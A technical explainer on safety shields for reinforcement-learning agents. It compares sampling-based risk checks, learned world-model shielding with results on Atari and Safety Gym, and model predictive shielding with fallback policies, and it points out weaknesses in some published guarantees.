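A 10 percent limit is very loose for a serious accident. Suppose instead that the limit is 1 in 10,000, and that none of the shield's rollouts fails. If the true risk were $p$, the probability of seeing no failure in $m$ rollouts would be $(1-p)^m$. To rule out a risk of $p$ or more with confidence $1-\delta$, this must be at most $\delta$, so

$$m \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{p}.$$

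For 95 percent confidence, that is roughly $3/p$, or about 30,000 rollouts. The Hoeffding formula with $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ gives about 184 million.

| Risk limit | Rollouts if none fails | Hoeffding, with $\varepsilon$ equal to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 185 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 18,445 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,844,440 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 184,443,973 |

Most of the gap arises because the calculations cover different ranges of risk. The Hoeffding formula guarantees the same precision for every possible $p$, including 0.5, where the results vary most. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, the variance of a single result is about 2,500 times smaller. If the risk were known beforehand to be about that size, roughly 38,000 rollouts would be enough to estimate it to within 0.0001. The zero-failure calculation also gives only an upper limit on the risk, and it applies only if every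 rollout is safe.

Even actions well below the risk limit often fail a test that requires 30,000 rollouts without a failure. An action with a true risk of 1 in 20,000, half the limit, passes only 22 percent of the time, and one with a risk of 1 in 100,000 still fails about a quarter of the time. A designer could decide beforehand to allow one failure, but the shield would then need about 47,400 rollouts. Adding rollouts only after a failure occurs would be another form of the stopping mistake.

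When no sampled rollout fails, the usual confidence interval, an estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error, is useless. The estimated failure probability and its standard error are both zero, so the interval is $0 \pm 0$, which would mean the accident is impossible.

The Atari emulator runs 6,000 steps a second, so 30,000 rollouts of 20 steps take 100 seconds. The 184 million rollouts would take a week. Both are too slow for a check before every action, though 100 seconds would be acceptable for a test before deployment.

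### Simulating accidents more often

In plain sampling, nearly all rollouts end without an accident. Importance sampling makes accidents more frequent in the simulation and gives each one less weight to compensate. Suppose *along* leads to a slip once in 10,000 times, and every slip ends in the acid. The shield can simulate a floor on which the robot slips half the time and count each slip as $0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002$ of an accident. In 100 rollouts there are about 50 slips, so the estimate is about $50 \times 0.0002/100 = 0.0001$. Its standard error is 10 percent of the true risk. Plain sampling would need about a million rollouts to be as precise.

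In general, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} w(\tau_i)\,X_i,$$

where the weight $w(\tau)$ is the probability of the trace under the real dynamics divided by its probability in the altered simulation. The estimate is right on average as long as the altered simulation can produce every failing trace that can really occur.

The weight is a product with one factor per altered step, which can bring back exponential growth. Suppose that after the first slippery spot, the robot crosses 19 more where slips are just as rare but harmless. If the simulation makes it slip half the time there too, and the shield multiplies all 20 factors, the variance of the estimate roughly doubles with each spot. The shield then needs about a hundred times as many rollouts as it would with plain sampling. The simulation therefore has to alter only the steps that affect whether an accident happens,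 which is difficult without knowing how accidents happen.

The altered simulation can also concentrate on the wrong failures. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which estimates how often language models produce rare outputs, calls this under-coverage. If the altered simulation seldom produces a failure that is fairly likely in reality, that failure gets a very large weight when it does appear. In most runs it doesn't appear, and the estimate is too low.

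Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, train neural networks to choose the disturbances based on the system's current state. They tested the method on a simulated F-16 whose automatic controller has to pull up before it hits the ground. The disturbances are errors added to the aircraft's readings of its orientation and rotation over 200 steps. The true risk of a crash, measured with 10 million plain rollouts, was 6.6 in 100,000. With 50,000 rollouts, their estimates were off by 9 percent on average, compared with 74 percent for plain sampling, which would produce only about three crashes in that many rollouts. Plain sampling would need roughly 1.2 million rollouts, about 24 times as many, to match the 9 percent. This comparison doesn't count the time to train the networks.

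One of their comparisons shows under-coverage. A pendulum could fall left or right, but an older importance-sampling method learned to push it only one way. Its estimates were about half the true risk, and they varied so little between trials that repeating the test would not have revealed the error.

### Copying the rollouts that come close

Importance splitting also estimates the risk, but without changing the probabilities. It divides the path to an accident into stages and multiplies the probabilities of getting from each stage to the next. Suppose a robot must cross six lines in turn to reach the acid, and it crosses each line with probability 0.1 once it has crossed the one before. The total risk is then one in a million. The shield starts 1,000 rollouts, and about 100 of them cross the first line. It saves the states they reach, starts 1,000 new rollouts from those states, and repeats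 this for each remaining line. After 6,000 partial rollouts, the estimate has a relative standard error of about 23 percent if the restarts are close to independent. With 6,000 plain rollouts, the chance of seeing at least one accident would be 0.6 percent.

*SCARCE* (2026) gives the general rates for subset simulation, which uses the same product. The number of rollouts grows with $\log(1/p)$, compared with $1/p$ for plain sampling. The shield needs a simulator that can restart from a saved state, and some randomness must remain after the restart, or all the copies will do the same thing.

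Splitting depends on a good measure of how close a state is to an accident. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) scores simulated drives by how near the car comes to breaking a traffic rule, discards those that miss the current threshold, and replaces them with new continuations of the others. Dengler, Budde and Carnevali (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting*, explain that with too few thresholds, most rollouts fail to reach the next one, and with too many, the simulator spends its time on copying.

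The same group had shown how much the measure matters in an earlier experiment on equipment failure, with no learning agent involved. Dengler, Budde and colleagues (2025), in *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting*, simulated a system that breaks down if four components fail in a particular order before a deadline. From 318 million plain runs, which took 30 hours, they put the probability at about 5.2 in 10 million. They then gave each method 30 minutes:

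| Method | Runs | Estimate, in units of one in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 5,445,630 | 1.8 ± 3.6 |
| Splitting by component states only | 320,736 | 7.1 ± 7.0 |
| Splitting that also uses the timers, looking 10 events back | 334,507 | 4.3 ± 1.4 |
| The same, looking 22 events back | 151,576 | 11 ± 4.6 |

The plain estimate corresponds to a single breakdown in 5.4 million runs. Plain sampling would need about 100 million runs, or nine to ten hours, to match the precision of the best splitting method, which was about 19 times as fast. But splitting by component states alone did worse than plain sampling, and looking too far back produced an interval that missed the true value. Dengler and colleagues say they designed this model to suit their method, so the saving may be smaller on other models.

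### Searching for the likeliest accident

Adaptive stress testing finds failures but doesn't estimate how likely a failure is overall. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes it as a separate reinforcement-learning problem. A second agent, the adversary, controls disturbances such as sensor errors or the movements of other vehicles. It earns reward for causing a failure, and more if the disturbances were likely. Over many simulations, it learns to steer the system towards its most probable failure.

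A failure found in this way proves that the system can fail in the simulator. But Delecki and colleagues point out that such searches tend to converge on one failure and leave the others unexplored. A search that finds nothing is only weak evidence of safety, because a better adversary might have found a failure.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the most relevant recent test, compared plain sampling with adaptive stress testing and another learned search, DiFS, on a commercial driving planner.

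Plain sampling found no failure in over 2,000 episodes, while the two searches each found failures within 300. These results are compatible because 2,000 safe episodes only support a failure rate below about 1 in 670. The failures the searches found don't show how far below 1 in 670 the rate lies, so a shield with a probability limit can't block or allow an action on this evidence alone.

### From one decision to a whole episode

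All these estimates concern a single decision, but an agent may make thousands of decisions in an episode. Suppose every action it takes has passed a check with fresh rollouts, a risk limit of $\Delta$ and a confidence of $1-\delta$. An accident on the next step can then happen in two ways. The check may have passed an action that is riskier than the limit, which has a probability of at most $\delta$, or the action may be within the limit and the agent unlucky, which has a probability of at most $\Delta$. By the union bound, the risk over $N$ decisions satisfies

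$$\Pr(\text{accident during the episode}) \le N(\Delta + \delta).$$

The bound doesn't require the decisions to be independent, but it can be pessimistic. For the agent that takes a 10 percent risk four times, it gives 40 percent instead of 34, even without estimation errors. With 1,000 decisions, a 10 percent limit and 95 percent confidence, it gives 150, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. It also doesn't cover steps on which the shield substitutes an unchecked action.

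Lowering $\delta$ adds relatively few rollouts because their number depends only on its logarithm. With an error of 0.05, dividing $\delta$ by 1,000 raises the number from 738 to 2,120. A lower $\Delta$ requires many more rollouts. To keep the risk of the whole episode below 1 percent, the designer could set both $\Delta$ and $\delta$ to 5 in a million. Even if no rollout fails, each decision then takes about 2.4 million rollouts, or 2.3 hours at the emulator's speed with a horizon of 20.

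If the agent keeps to the policy that the shield sampled, the shield can check less often, because each estimate covers the next 20 steps. Fifty checks are enough for 1,000 decisions, so $\Delta$ and $\delta$ can both be 1 in 10,000, and each check takes about 92,000 rollouts, or five minutes. If the shield overrides an action between two checks, the agent has departed from the sampled policy and the last estimate no longer applies.

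## What changes when the rollouts run in a learned world model?

A sampled check needs a simulator that can start from the agent's current state and run faster than the real environment. Such simulators exist for Atari games but not for most factories or roads. A shield can instead use a world model, which is a simulator that the agent learns from its own experience. This removes the need for an emulator or a hand-written model, and hundreds of rollouts can run at the same time. However, extra rollouts only bring the estimate closer to the model's prediction, and the model may be wrong about the environment.

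### Running 512 futures at once

An Atari screen has 210 × 160 pixels with three colour values each, or 100,800 numbers, and most of them have no effect on what happens next. Goodall and Belardinelli build their shield on DreamerV3, a general-purpose learning system whose world model compresses the screen into 32 variables with 32 possible values each. A memory vector $h_t$ summarises the earlier steps. At each step, three networks work together:

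1. The recurrent network updates the memory from the previous memory, variables and action: $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$.
2. The encoder looks at the new screen $o_t$ and draws the variables $z_t$ from a distribution $q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)$.
3. The transition predictor guesses the same variables without the screen, by drawing $\hat z_t$ from $p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)$.

Training brings the guess closer to the encoder's result. Once the guesses are good enough, the model can continue without screens by feeding each $\hat z_t$ and the policy's next action back into the first network. Other small networks predict the reward, the end of the episode and, for a shield, the safety cost of each compact state. Each guess is a random draw, so rollouts from the same state can differ.

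A graphics processor can advance many compact states in one operation. A check with 512 rollouts of 15 steps takes 7,680 model steps, but the processor can complete them in 15 rounds because only steps within the same rollout must run in order. A single copy of the Atari emulator, running at 6,000 frames a second, would need about ten seconds for 512 rollouts of 30 four-frame steps.

The delay before each action depends on the processor and the size of the networks as well as the number of model steps. An agent that acts on every fourth frame makes 15 decisions a second, so a shield that keeps up with the game has about 67 milliseconds per decision, or 4.4 milliseconds per round. In an earlier version of the work, Goodall and Belardinelli write that their shield runs during training without substantial overhead, but neither version reports a time per decision. The experiments don't test whether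 the shield can keep up with the game, because the emulator pauses until the shield finishes. One training run includes 10 million decisions at 7,680 model steps each, or about 77 billion model steps in total.

### Latent shielding

He, León and Belardinelli (2021), in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, introduced the idea of shielding inside a world model and called it latent shielding, after the "latent" (compact) states. They add a classifier to the model and train it on the agent's own violations to label compact states as safe or unsafe. Before each action, the shield does the following:

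1. It takes the proposed action in the model and continues for $H$ steps with the agent's policy, plus a little random noise to cover more possibilities.
2. It repeats this $N$ times and counts the rollouts that contain an unsafe state.
3. If the share of unsafe rollouts exceeds a threshold, it tries the other actions until it finds a safe rollout.
4. If it finds none, it takes a random action.

He et al. also replace the agent's reward with a penalty whenever a violation occurs or the shield intervenes, so the agent gradually learns to propose safer actions.

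When a shield relies on a learned classifier, the classifier may at first label every state as unsafe. The shield then keeps the agent from exploring, and the classifier never gets the data that would correct it. To avoid this, He and colleagues introduce the shield gradually. In one of their environments, it stays off for the first 10 episodes, then runs in every third episode, then in every second, and in every episode after the 30th. Over the first 100 episodes, agents trained with this schedule collected more reward than agents shielded from the start.

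They tested the method in two small environments, with five training runs each. In the first, the agent sees a picture of a grid, either fixed or computer-generated, and has to reach targets without entering red squares. In the second, a car has to drive as close as possible to the edge of a cliff, and at each step its controls may stick, making it repeat the previous action. A comparison agent used the bounded-prescience shield of Giacobbe and colleagues, which runs the real simulator.

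| Environment | Test violations per episode: no shield | Latent shield | Simulator shield | Training violations: no shield | Latent shield | Simulator shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid | 2.25 | 0.30 | 0 | 2,306 | 1,262 | 0 |
| Generated grids | 33.7 | 4.50 | 0 | 15,309 | 14,018 | 0 |
| Cliff, controls stick 10% of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 58 | 24 |
| Cliff, controls stick 50% of the time | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 158 | 92 | 80 |

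In both grids, the latent shield reduced violations after training to about a seventh. During training in the generated grids, it prevented only 8 percent of violations, which is well within the variation between runs. The simulator shield prevented every violation in the grids, but agents using it collected less reward there.

He et al. highlight the last row, where the latent shield did slightly better in testing than the simulator shield with 10 or 20 rollouts (the paper gives both numbers) instead of 1,024. But the standard deviations are 0.84 and 1.18, so the results don't show that either shield is safer. The simulator shield also had to round the car's acceleration to one of four values.

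The latent shield looked only two steps ahead in the grids and six at the cliff. Goodall and Belardinelli later give its horizon as 15 steps, but that was the length of the rollouts used to train the agent. Two steps are enough to avoid a red square, since the agent can always turn away from one, but they wouldn't reveal the acid at the end of the conveyor belt. Twenty rollouts also leave a large sampling error. With a threshold of 15 percent, an action with a 30 percent risk still passes about 11 percent of the time.

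He and colleagues also compared the agents' world models. The agent with the simulator shield never entered a red square during training, and its model made worse predictions than the latent-shielded agent's. They suggest that the model had trouble representing squares the agent had never visited. A learned shield needs examples of the accidents it is supposed to prevent, and He and colleagues accept violations during training as necessary unless the model can learn from other data first.

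### A safe policy and two critics

Approximate model-based shielding, which Goodall and Belardinelli published in 2023, extends latent shielding to longer horizons and harder games. It trains several components together:

- The **task policy** learns to collect reward and proposes the actions.
- The **safe policy** learns to keep predicted costs low, ignores reward, and takes over when a proposed action fails the check.
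- The **cost predictor** replaces the classifier. Its target is 0 for a safe state and a fixed cost $C$, set to 10, for an unsafe one.
- Two **safety critics** estimate the future cost from a state if the task policy stays in control.

When the timing of a violation is uncertain, the cost predictor can spread the expected cost over several steps. Suppose the model predicts that a laser will hit the player at one of three steps, all equally likely. A classifier might give each step a one-third chance of a violation and label all three as safe. The cost predictor can assign a cost of about 3.3 to each step, so the sum comes close to the full cost of 10.

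The critics let the shield consider events after the end of a rollout. Goodall and Belardinelli stop each rollout after 15 steps because the model's errors add up, and the critics then estimate the cost of what would follow. A discount factor $\gamma = 0.997$ reduces later costs slightly. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the critics' estimates for the last state, the total cost of a rollout $\tau$ is

$$\text{cost}(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{H-1} \gamma^{t-1} c_t + \min(v_1, v_2).$$

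The rollout counts as safe if its cost is below $\gamma^{T-1} C$, where $T$ is the target horizon of 30 steps. With the published settings, this threshold is $0.997^{29} \times 10 \approx 9.17$. A violation at step 30 adds exactly this much to the rollout's cost, and an earlier violation adds more.

To train the critics, the system runs rollouts in the world model, sums the predicted costs along each one, and adds a critic's estimate of the costs after the last step. These estimates come from slowly updated copies of the critics, which keeps the training targets stable. Another network predicts violations, and the system ignores all costs after the first predicted violation. Without this cutoff, two distant violations could add up to the cost of a near one.

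Taking the minimum of the two critics' estimates guards against overestimating danger, which would make the shield too restrictive. But for a shield, underestimating danger is usually the more serious error. If one critic estimates 9.5 and the other 8.8, the rollout counts as safe even though the first critic predicts a violation.

### What the critics can miss

For a rollout without critics, the threshold test is exact if the predicted costs are exact. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that any trace whose cost falls below the threshold contains no violation. They say that a similar result holds with critics that accurately estimate the expected costs beyond the rollout. But even accurate critics don't make the test exact, because an expected cost is an average over many possible futures.

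Critics work well when a long conveyor belt carries the agent into acid. If a rollout ends on the belt 12 steps before the acid, the agent can no longer avoid it, so an accurate critic estimates a cost of more than 9.6 and the rollout fails the safety check. The shield can therefore detect an irrecoverable state without simulating the remaining steps.

Suppose a rollout ends at a crossing where the robot has an even chance of hitting a forklift on the next step. An accurate critic estimates a cost of 5, which is below the threshold, so the rollout passes. If all 512 rollouts end at this crossing, the shield counts no failures and estimates the risk as zero, though half of the real futures end in a collision. After 15 steps without a violation, a rollout fails only if the critics estimate that a later violation is almost certain.

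A lower threshold wouldn't solve this, because a single discounted cost doesn't show whether a violation is unlikely or just distant. A cost of 5 can also mean a certain violation about 230 steps away, far beyond the target horizon. The published shield therefore simulates 15 steps and then detects only near-certain violations, which is weaker than estimating the risk over the full 30 steps.

### The acceptance test in numbers

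Goodall and Belardinelli set the risk limit $\Delta$ to 0.1 and the allowed error $\varepsilon$ to 0.09, so the estimated risk of an accepted action can be at most $\Delta - \varepsilon = 0.01$. With 512 rollouts, the shield accepts an action if at most five are unsafe and overrides it otherwise.

With the true dynamics, the Hoeffding bound puts the probability $\delta$ that the estimate is off by at least 0.09 at no more than

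$$\delta = 2e^{-2 \times 512 \times 0.09^2} \approx 0.0005.$$

For a learned model, their theorem reserves half of the allowed error for the model, which leaves only 0.045 for sampling. The same 512 rollouts then give

$$\delta = 2e^{-512 \times 0.09^2 / 2} \approx 0.25.$$

$\delta$ is about 0.13 if we count only errors that make an action look too safe. The published settings list $\delta = 0.01$, which would take 1,138 rollouts even under this one-sided formula. The earlier version of the work gives $\delta$ as about 0.1 for the same sample size.

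These figures come from a general bound, so they don't mean that a quarter or an eighth of dangerous actions get through. The rule of 507 safe rollouts is very strict. Ignoring the critics, an action with a 1 percent risk in the model passes 59 percent of the time, one with a 2 percent risk passes 6 percent of the time, and one with a 10 percent risk almost never passes. The nominal limit of 10 percent therefore works more like a limit of 1 percent. If a dangerous action does pass, the cause is much more likely to be an error in the model or the critics than an unlucky sample.

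### How model errors accumulate

The theorem for learned models limits how far the model may be wrong at each step. It measures this by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the real environment and the model assign to any event. This distance $\alpha$ must satisfy

$$\alpha \le \frac{\varepsilon}{n}$$

in every state, where $n$ is the horizon. With $\varepsilon = 0.09$ and 30 steps, the limit is 0.003. If the real robot slips 10 percent of the time, the model may predict a slip with a probability between 9.7 and 10.3 percent, provided it has everything else right.

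The proof first shows that small errors add up, so after $t$ steps the predicted and real state distributions can differ by up to $\alpha t$. It then bounds the difference between the predicted and real 30-step risk by $\alpha n/2 = 0.045$.

That second bound is too low. Suppose the real robot has a 0.3 percent chance of falling into the acid at each step, and the model gives it none. The model meets the limit of 0.003 at every step, but over 30 steps the real risk is

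$$1 - 0.997^{30} \approx 0.086,$$

while the predicted risk is zero. The proof goes wrong because it compares the states visited on average over the whole rollout. On average, half the steps come before the fall, but a rollout with a single fall is a failure from start to finish.

In general, an action's real risk and its risk in the model can differ by almost $\alpha n = 0.09$, which leaves none of the allowed error for sampling. An action with a real risk of about 10 percent could have a risk of only 1.4 percent in the model, and it would then pass the 507-rollout test about 28 percent of the time. Halving the permitted error per step to 0.0015 restores the margin for sampling error.

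A larger model error can hide a much greater danger. If the real chance of a fall is 1 percent per step and the model again predicts none, the real risk over 30 steps is 26 percent, yet every simulated rollout is safe, whether the check runs 512 of them or five million.

Even a limit of 0.003 is hard to establish from data. Goodall and Belardinelli prove a bound on the number of observations needed in small environments where the agent counts how often each action leads to each state. In a gridworld with four actions and four possible next states, the bound requires about 11.5 million trials of every action in a single state for 95 percent confidence, which is more than the 10 million decisions in their whole Atari run. The bound covers the worst case, so a model may well be accurate after far fewer trials, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

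Neural world models have no such counts. Goodall and Belardinelli instead use the result that the mismatch between predicted and encoded compact states is an upper bound on the mismatch between the underlying real states. This result assumes that the compact state keeps everything relevant from the agent's history. DreamerV3's training reduces the mismatch, but that doesn't show it is below 0.003 in any particular state. Goodall and Belardinelli point out that the model may only need to be this accurate in states that matter for safety. Those are often states a successful shield keeps the agent away from, so the model gets little new data about them.

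The critics only partly help with accumulated error. Their training rollouts start from real observations and last only 15 steps, so errors have less time to build up than in one long simulation. But the critics still learn from what happens in the model. If the model doesn't simulate slipping, they learn that slipping carries no penalty, and the safe policy learns nothing about how to avoid it.

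### Violations in five Atari games

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the shield on five Atari games with sticky actions, using safety labels from Giacobbe and colleagues. The agents had to avoid crashing in Enduro, a racing game, and losing energy or lives in Kung-Fu Master. In Seaquest, surfacing without a rescued diver also counted as a violation. Each agent trained for 10 million decisions. The table gives the total violations during training for DreamerV3 without a shield, with the shield, and with a penalty that increases when the agent exceeds a cost limit.

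| Game | No shield | Shield | Change with shield | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | −33% | 16,802 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | −92% | 359,018 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | −21% | 174,217 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 10,936 | −97% | 567,559 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | −45% | 64,679 |

The shield reduced violations in all five games, but by very different amounts. The reduction was smallest on Enduro, where two older agents that use neither a world model nor a shield had fewer violations than the shielded agent (129,012 for IQN and 108,000 for Rainbow). Goodall and Belardinelli found no clear reason for this and suggest that DreamerV3 may be less suited to the game.

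The shielded agent also achieved much higher scores in some games. Its best episode score was 44,467 in Assault, compared with 14,738 without the shield, and 145,550 in Seaquest, compared with 4,860. This is probably because avoiding violations helps the player in these games, for example by keeping it alive longer. Avoiding violations wouldn't raise scores in an environment where the most rewarding route is also dangerous.

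Each of these results comes from a single training run, so they don't show how much the outcome depends on chance. Goodall and Belardinelli built the earlier version of the shield on DreamerV2 and also ran it once per game. It reduced violations by 27 percent in Assault and 69 percent in Seaquest, but it lowered the best score in Seaquest from 11,400 to 7,040, while the later version raised the best score there thirtyfold. The two versions used different world models and differed in the exact rule for surfacing. Separating the effects of these differences from chance would take repeated runs.

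The totals also include early training, when the model, the critics and the safe policy have learned little. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that there are few guarantees at this stage and suggest starting with existing data. A violation could result from an error in the model, a critic's low estimate or a poor choice by the safe policy, whose actions the shield carries out without checking them. The tests don't separate these causes or compare the learned shield with one that uses the emulator, which Goodall and Belardinelli considered too slow for training. Running the emulator on a sample of the accepted actions would have shown how often the learned shield missed a violation.

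### When the policy and the shield fight for control

*Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) applies the same shield to Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. The robot sees camera images and sets two motor controls, each to any value between −1 and 1. It has to reach a series of goals without entering hazardous areas, and in one task it must also avoid vases. The fastest route often leads through a hazard, so safety and reward conflict more than in the Atari games.

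This conflict made the original shield unstable. The task policy steers the robot toward a goal behind a hazard, the safe policy brakes, and the task policy then proposes the same route again. Because the task policy is trained only on reward, it has no incentive to find a way around the hazard. The robot can get stuck alternating between the two policies, and its reward varies widely from one episode to the next.

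Goodall and Belardinelli therefore give the task policy information about safety during training. The simplest of their three methods subtracts predicted future costs from the return that the policy tries to increase. The other two also reduce the credit for reward, one for actions that the safe policy would have trouble recovering from and the other for simulated traces that violate the safety rule.

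They ran each method five times and compared it with a version of DreamerV3 that has an adjustable penalty and no shield. The results for the simplest method were:

| Task | Frames | Violations with shield | Violations with penalty only | Return with shield | Return with penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, hazards | 1 million | 9,354 | 24,996 | 17.3 | 19.2 |
| Point robot, hazards and vases | 1.5 million | 29,720 | 52,157 | 10.6 | 15.8 |
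| Car, hazards | 1 million | 11,423 | 28,639 | 8.9 | 11.2 |

The shield reduced violations by 43 to 63 percent across the three tasks, and the 95 percent confidence intervals for violations are far apart in each. This is stronger evidence than the single Atari runs. The robot also collected less reward with the shield, about a third less in the task with vases. The shielded agents learned more slowly and were still improving in that task when training ended. The agents being compared differ in both the shield and the form of the penalty, so the results don't show how much of the reduction comes from checking actions in the world model.

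Over 10 million frames of the first task, the simplest method became unstable and its return fell to 16.6. The other two methods gave similar results, with returns of 19.5 and 18.7, close to the 19.7 of the agent without a shield. Goodall and Belardinelli don't yet know whether either of these two methods is certain to settle on a good policy.

The new theorem covers continuous states and actions and corrects the limit on model error. It requires the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions, to be at most $\varepsilon^2/(2n^2)$ in every state. For the published settings this is $4.5 \times 10^{-6}$, which keeps the total variation distance at or below 0.0015 per step, half the earlier limit. For some simpler dynamics, such as linear systems with random noise, existing results show how much data a model needs to become this accurate. No such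 result is available for a neural network that learns from camera images.

The shield's settings are the same as for Atari, with 512 rollouts, 15 simulated steps and a target of 30. The safe policy has to be learned here too. Goodall and Belardinelli write that the agent remains safe after an override if the safe policy has converged. But convergence means only that the policy has stopped improving, and a converged policy can still lead to accidents.

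## Can a short check plus a fallback replace a long one?

A learned safe policy is an unreliable fallback if the shield first tests it in an emergency. The shield can instead simulate the fallback in advance and allow the agent's action only if the fallback could then bring the system to a state where it can stay safe indefinitely. This check simulates one path instead of a tree of futures, and under certain assumptions it proves safety for an unlimited time.

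### Keeping a way out at every step

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) calls this method model predictive shielding (MPS). MPS requires an invariant safe set, a set of safe states that some known policy never leaves. The dock on the factory floor is one, because a robot at the dock remains there if it chooses *stay*. A state is recoverable if the fallback policy can reach the invariant set from it within $N$ steps without entering an unsafe state.

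Before each action, the shield does the following:

1. It simulates the agent's proposed action for one step.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates the fallback policy for up to $N$ steps.
3. If this path safely reaches the invariant set, the shield lets the agent's action through.
4. If the path enters an unsafe state or the $N$ steps run out, the shield takes the fallback's action from the current state instead.

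The proof is by induction. Suppose the current state is recoverable. If the shield allows the agent's action, the next state is recoverable because the shield has just checked it. If the shield rejects the action, it applies the fallback, which works from the current state because that state is recoverable. If the system was $k$ steps from the invariant set under the fallback, it is now $k-1$ steps away, and if it was already inside the set, it stays inside. The next state is recoverable in both cases. Since every recoverable state is safe, a system that starts in one stays safe forever.

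The proof holds for any agent policy, including any neural network, but it assumes that the model is exact and deterministic, that the sensors locate every obstacle correctly, and that the system starts in the invariant set.

A short horizon can make an ordinary lookahead check miss danger, but it only makes MPS more cautious. For example, on a thirty-cell conveyor belt, with $N = 3$ and a fallback that heads for the dock, MPS rejects the action *on* because the robot is still on the belt when the check ends.

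The same rule helps when the shield runs out of time. Bastani points out that the shield can stop the simulation early and treat the state as unrecoverable. Unlike an exhaustive search, MPS always has a verified action ready.

The fallback can be a learned policy. Bastani suggests, for example, using reinforcement learning to train one that brings a running robot to a standstill. A badly trained fallback fails more checks and so restricts the agent more, but it doesn't make the system unsafe, whereas it could in Goodall and Belardinelli's shield.

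### Forty-one steps for a braking car

Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second, can brake at 5 m/s², and makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. Its fallback is to brake as hard as possible, and its invariant set consists of the states in which it is standing still clear of any obstacle. (This assumes that nothing else can drive into it.) Each step of braking takes 0.5 m/s off the speed, so the car stops after 40 steps and

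$$\frac{20^2}{2 \times 5} = 40 \text{ metres}.$$

If the proposed action is to hold speed, the check simulates one step of it and 40 steps of braking, 41 model steps in all. At 6,000 steps a second, the speed of the Atari emulator, this takes about 7 milliseconds. With five actions to choose from at each step, the car has $5^{40}$, or about $9 \times 10^{27}$, possible action sequences of 40 steps. Doubling the car's speed doubles the number of braking steps to 80 and squares the number of sequences.

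If a stationary truck is 43 metres ahead and the car holds its speed for one step, it will be 41 metres from the truck and can still stop in 40, so the shield allows the step. Another step at full speed would leave only 39 metres, so the shield brakes and the car stops one metre short of the truck. A search with a horizon of ten steps would let the car continue at full speed until it was about 18 metres away, too late to stop.

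The single path is enough only because nothing in this example is random. A fallback policy fixes the agent's choices, but chance can still lead to different outcomes. Suppose the road is wet in places, so braking varies between 4 and 5 m/s². One path is still enough, because weaker braking is always worse here. The shield simulates 50 steps at 4 m/s² and requires 50 metres. Most systems have no single worst case, so the shield has to follow every combination of outcomes, follow whole sets of states, or use an estimate from samples.

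*Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends MPS to systems with random disturbances. It computes a fallback for the current state, along with a resting point and an invariant set around that point, and keeps this fallback as long as following it leads to recoverable states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) also drops the assumption that the model is known. It learns the dynamics as a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a range of outcomes, and aims to prove safety up to a small probability of error. It still assumes the designer supplies a linear fallback policy and its invariant set.

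### Safe manoeuvres that the fallback doesn't know

An action that passes the check is proven to have a safe continuation, but an action that fails may still have one, because the shield tests only this particular fallback.

Suppose the truck is 41 metres ahead and the next lane is empty. If the car can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s², it can move over by 3.5 metres in about 1.7 seconds, and it travels 33 metres in that time. It could therefore pass the truck without slowing down. But its fallback can only brake, so the shield stops the car behind the truck, and it may stay stuck there.

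The designer can add a second fallback that changes lanes and then brakes. Testing it adds fewer than 60 model steps, and the proof still holds as long as the shield stores which fallback it verified and follows that one. Computation grows in proportion to the number of fallbacks, so testing dozens of them is practical, but the shield still misses any manoeuvre the designer left out.

Bastani describes an extreme case in which the fallback can only hold the robot at rest. The recoverable states are then exactly the resting points, and a robot restricted to them never moves. A better fallback makes more states recoverable, which gives the agent more freedom.

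Some systems can't safely be left at rest. A pole balanced on a moving cart falls at the slightest push, so the fallback must keep balancing it. Bastani computes a region around the upright position in which a simple linear controller provably keeps the pole from falling, and uses this region as the invariant set. The computation requires polynomial dynamics. For other systems, he uses a close polynomial approximation and acknowledges that the proof no longer applies, though he expects safety to hold in practice.

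### Planning a way around the obstacle

A fallback that always brakes can also prevent the agent from learning its task. Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, keep the MPS check but search for a better response when the agent's action fails it. A local planner looks for the sequence of actions that maximises

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \gamma^i R(s_i,a_i) + \gamma^n Q(s_n,a_n),$$

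where $R$ is the reward, $\gamma$ the discount factor and $Q$ the agent's own estimate of the reward after the plan ends. Every state in the plan must be recoverable by the original fallback. The shield takes the first action of the plan and starts again at the next step. If the planner finds nothing, the shield uses the original fallback. The safety proof for MPS carries over unchanged, because the system still moves only between recoverable states.

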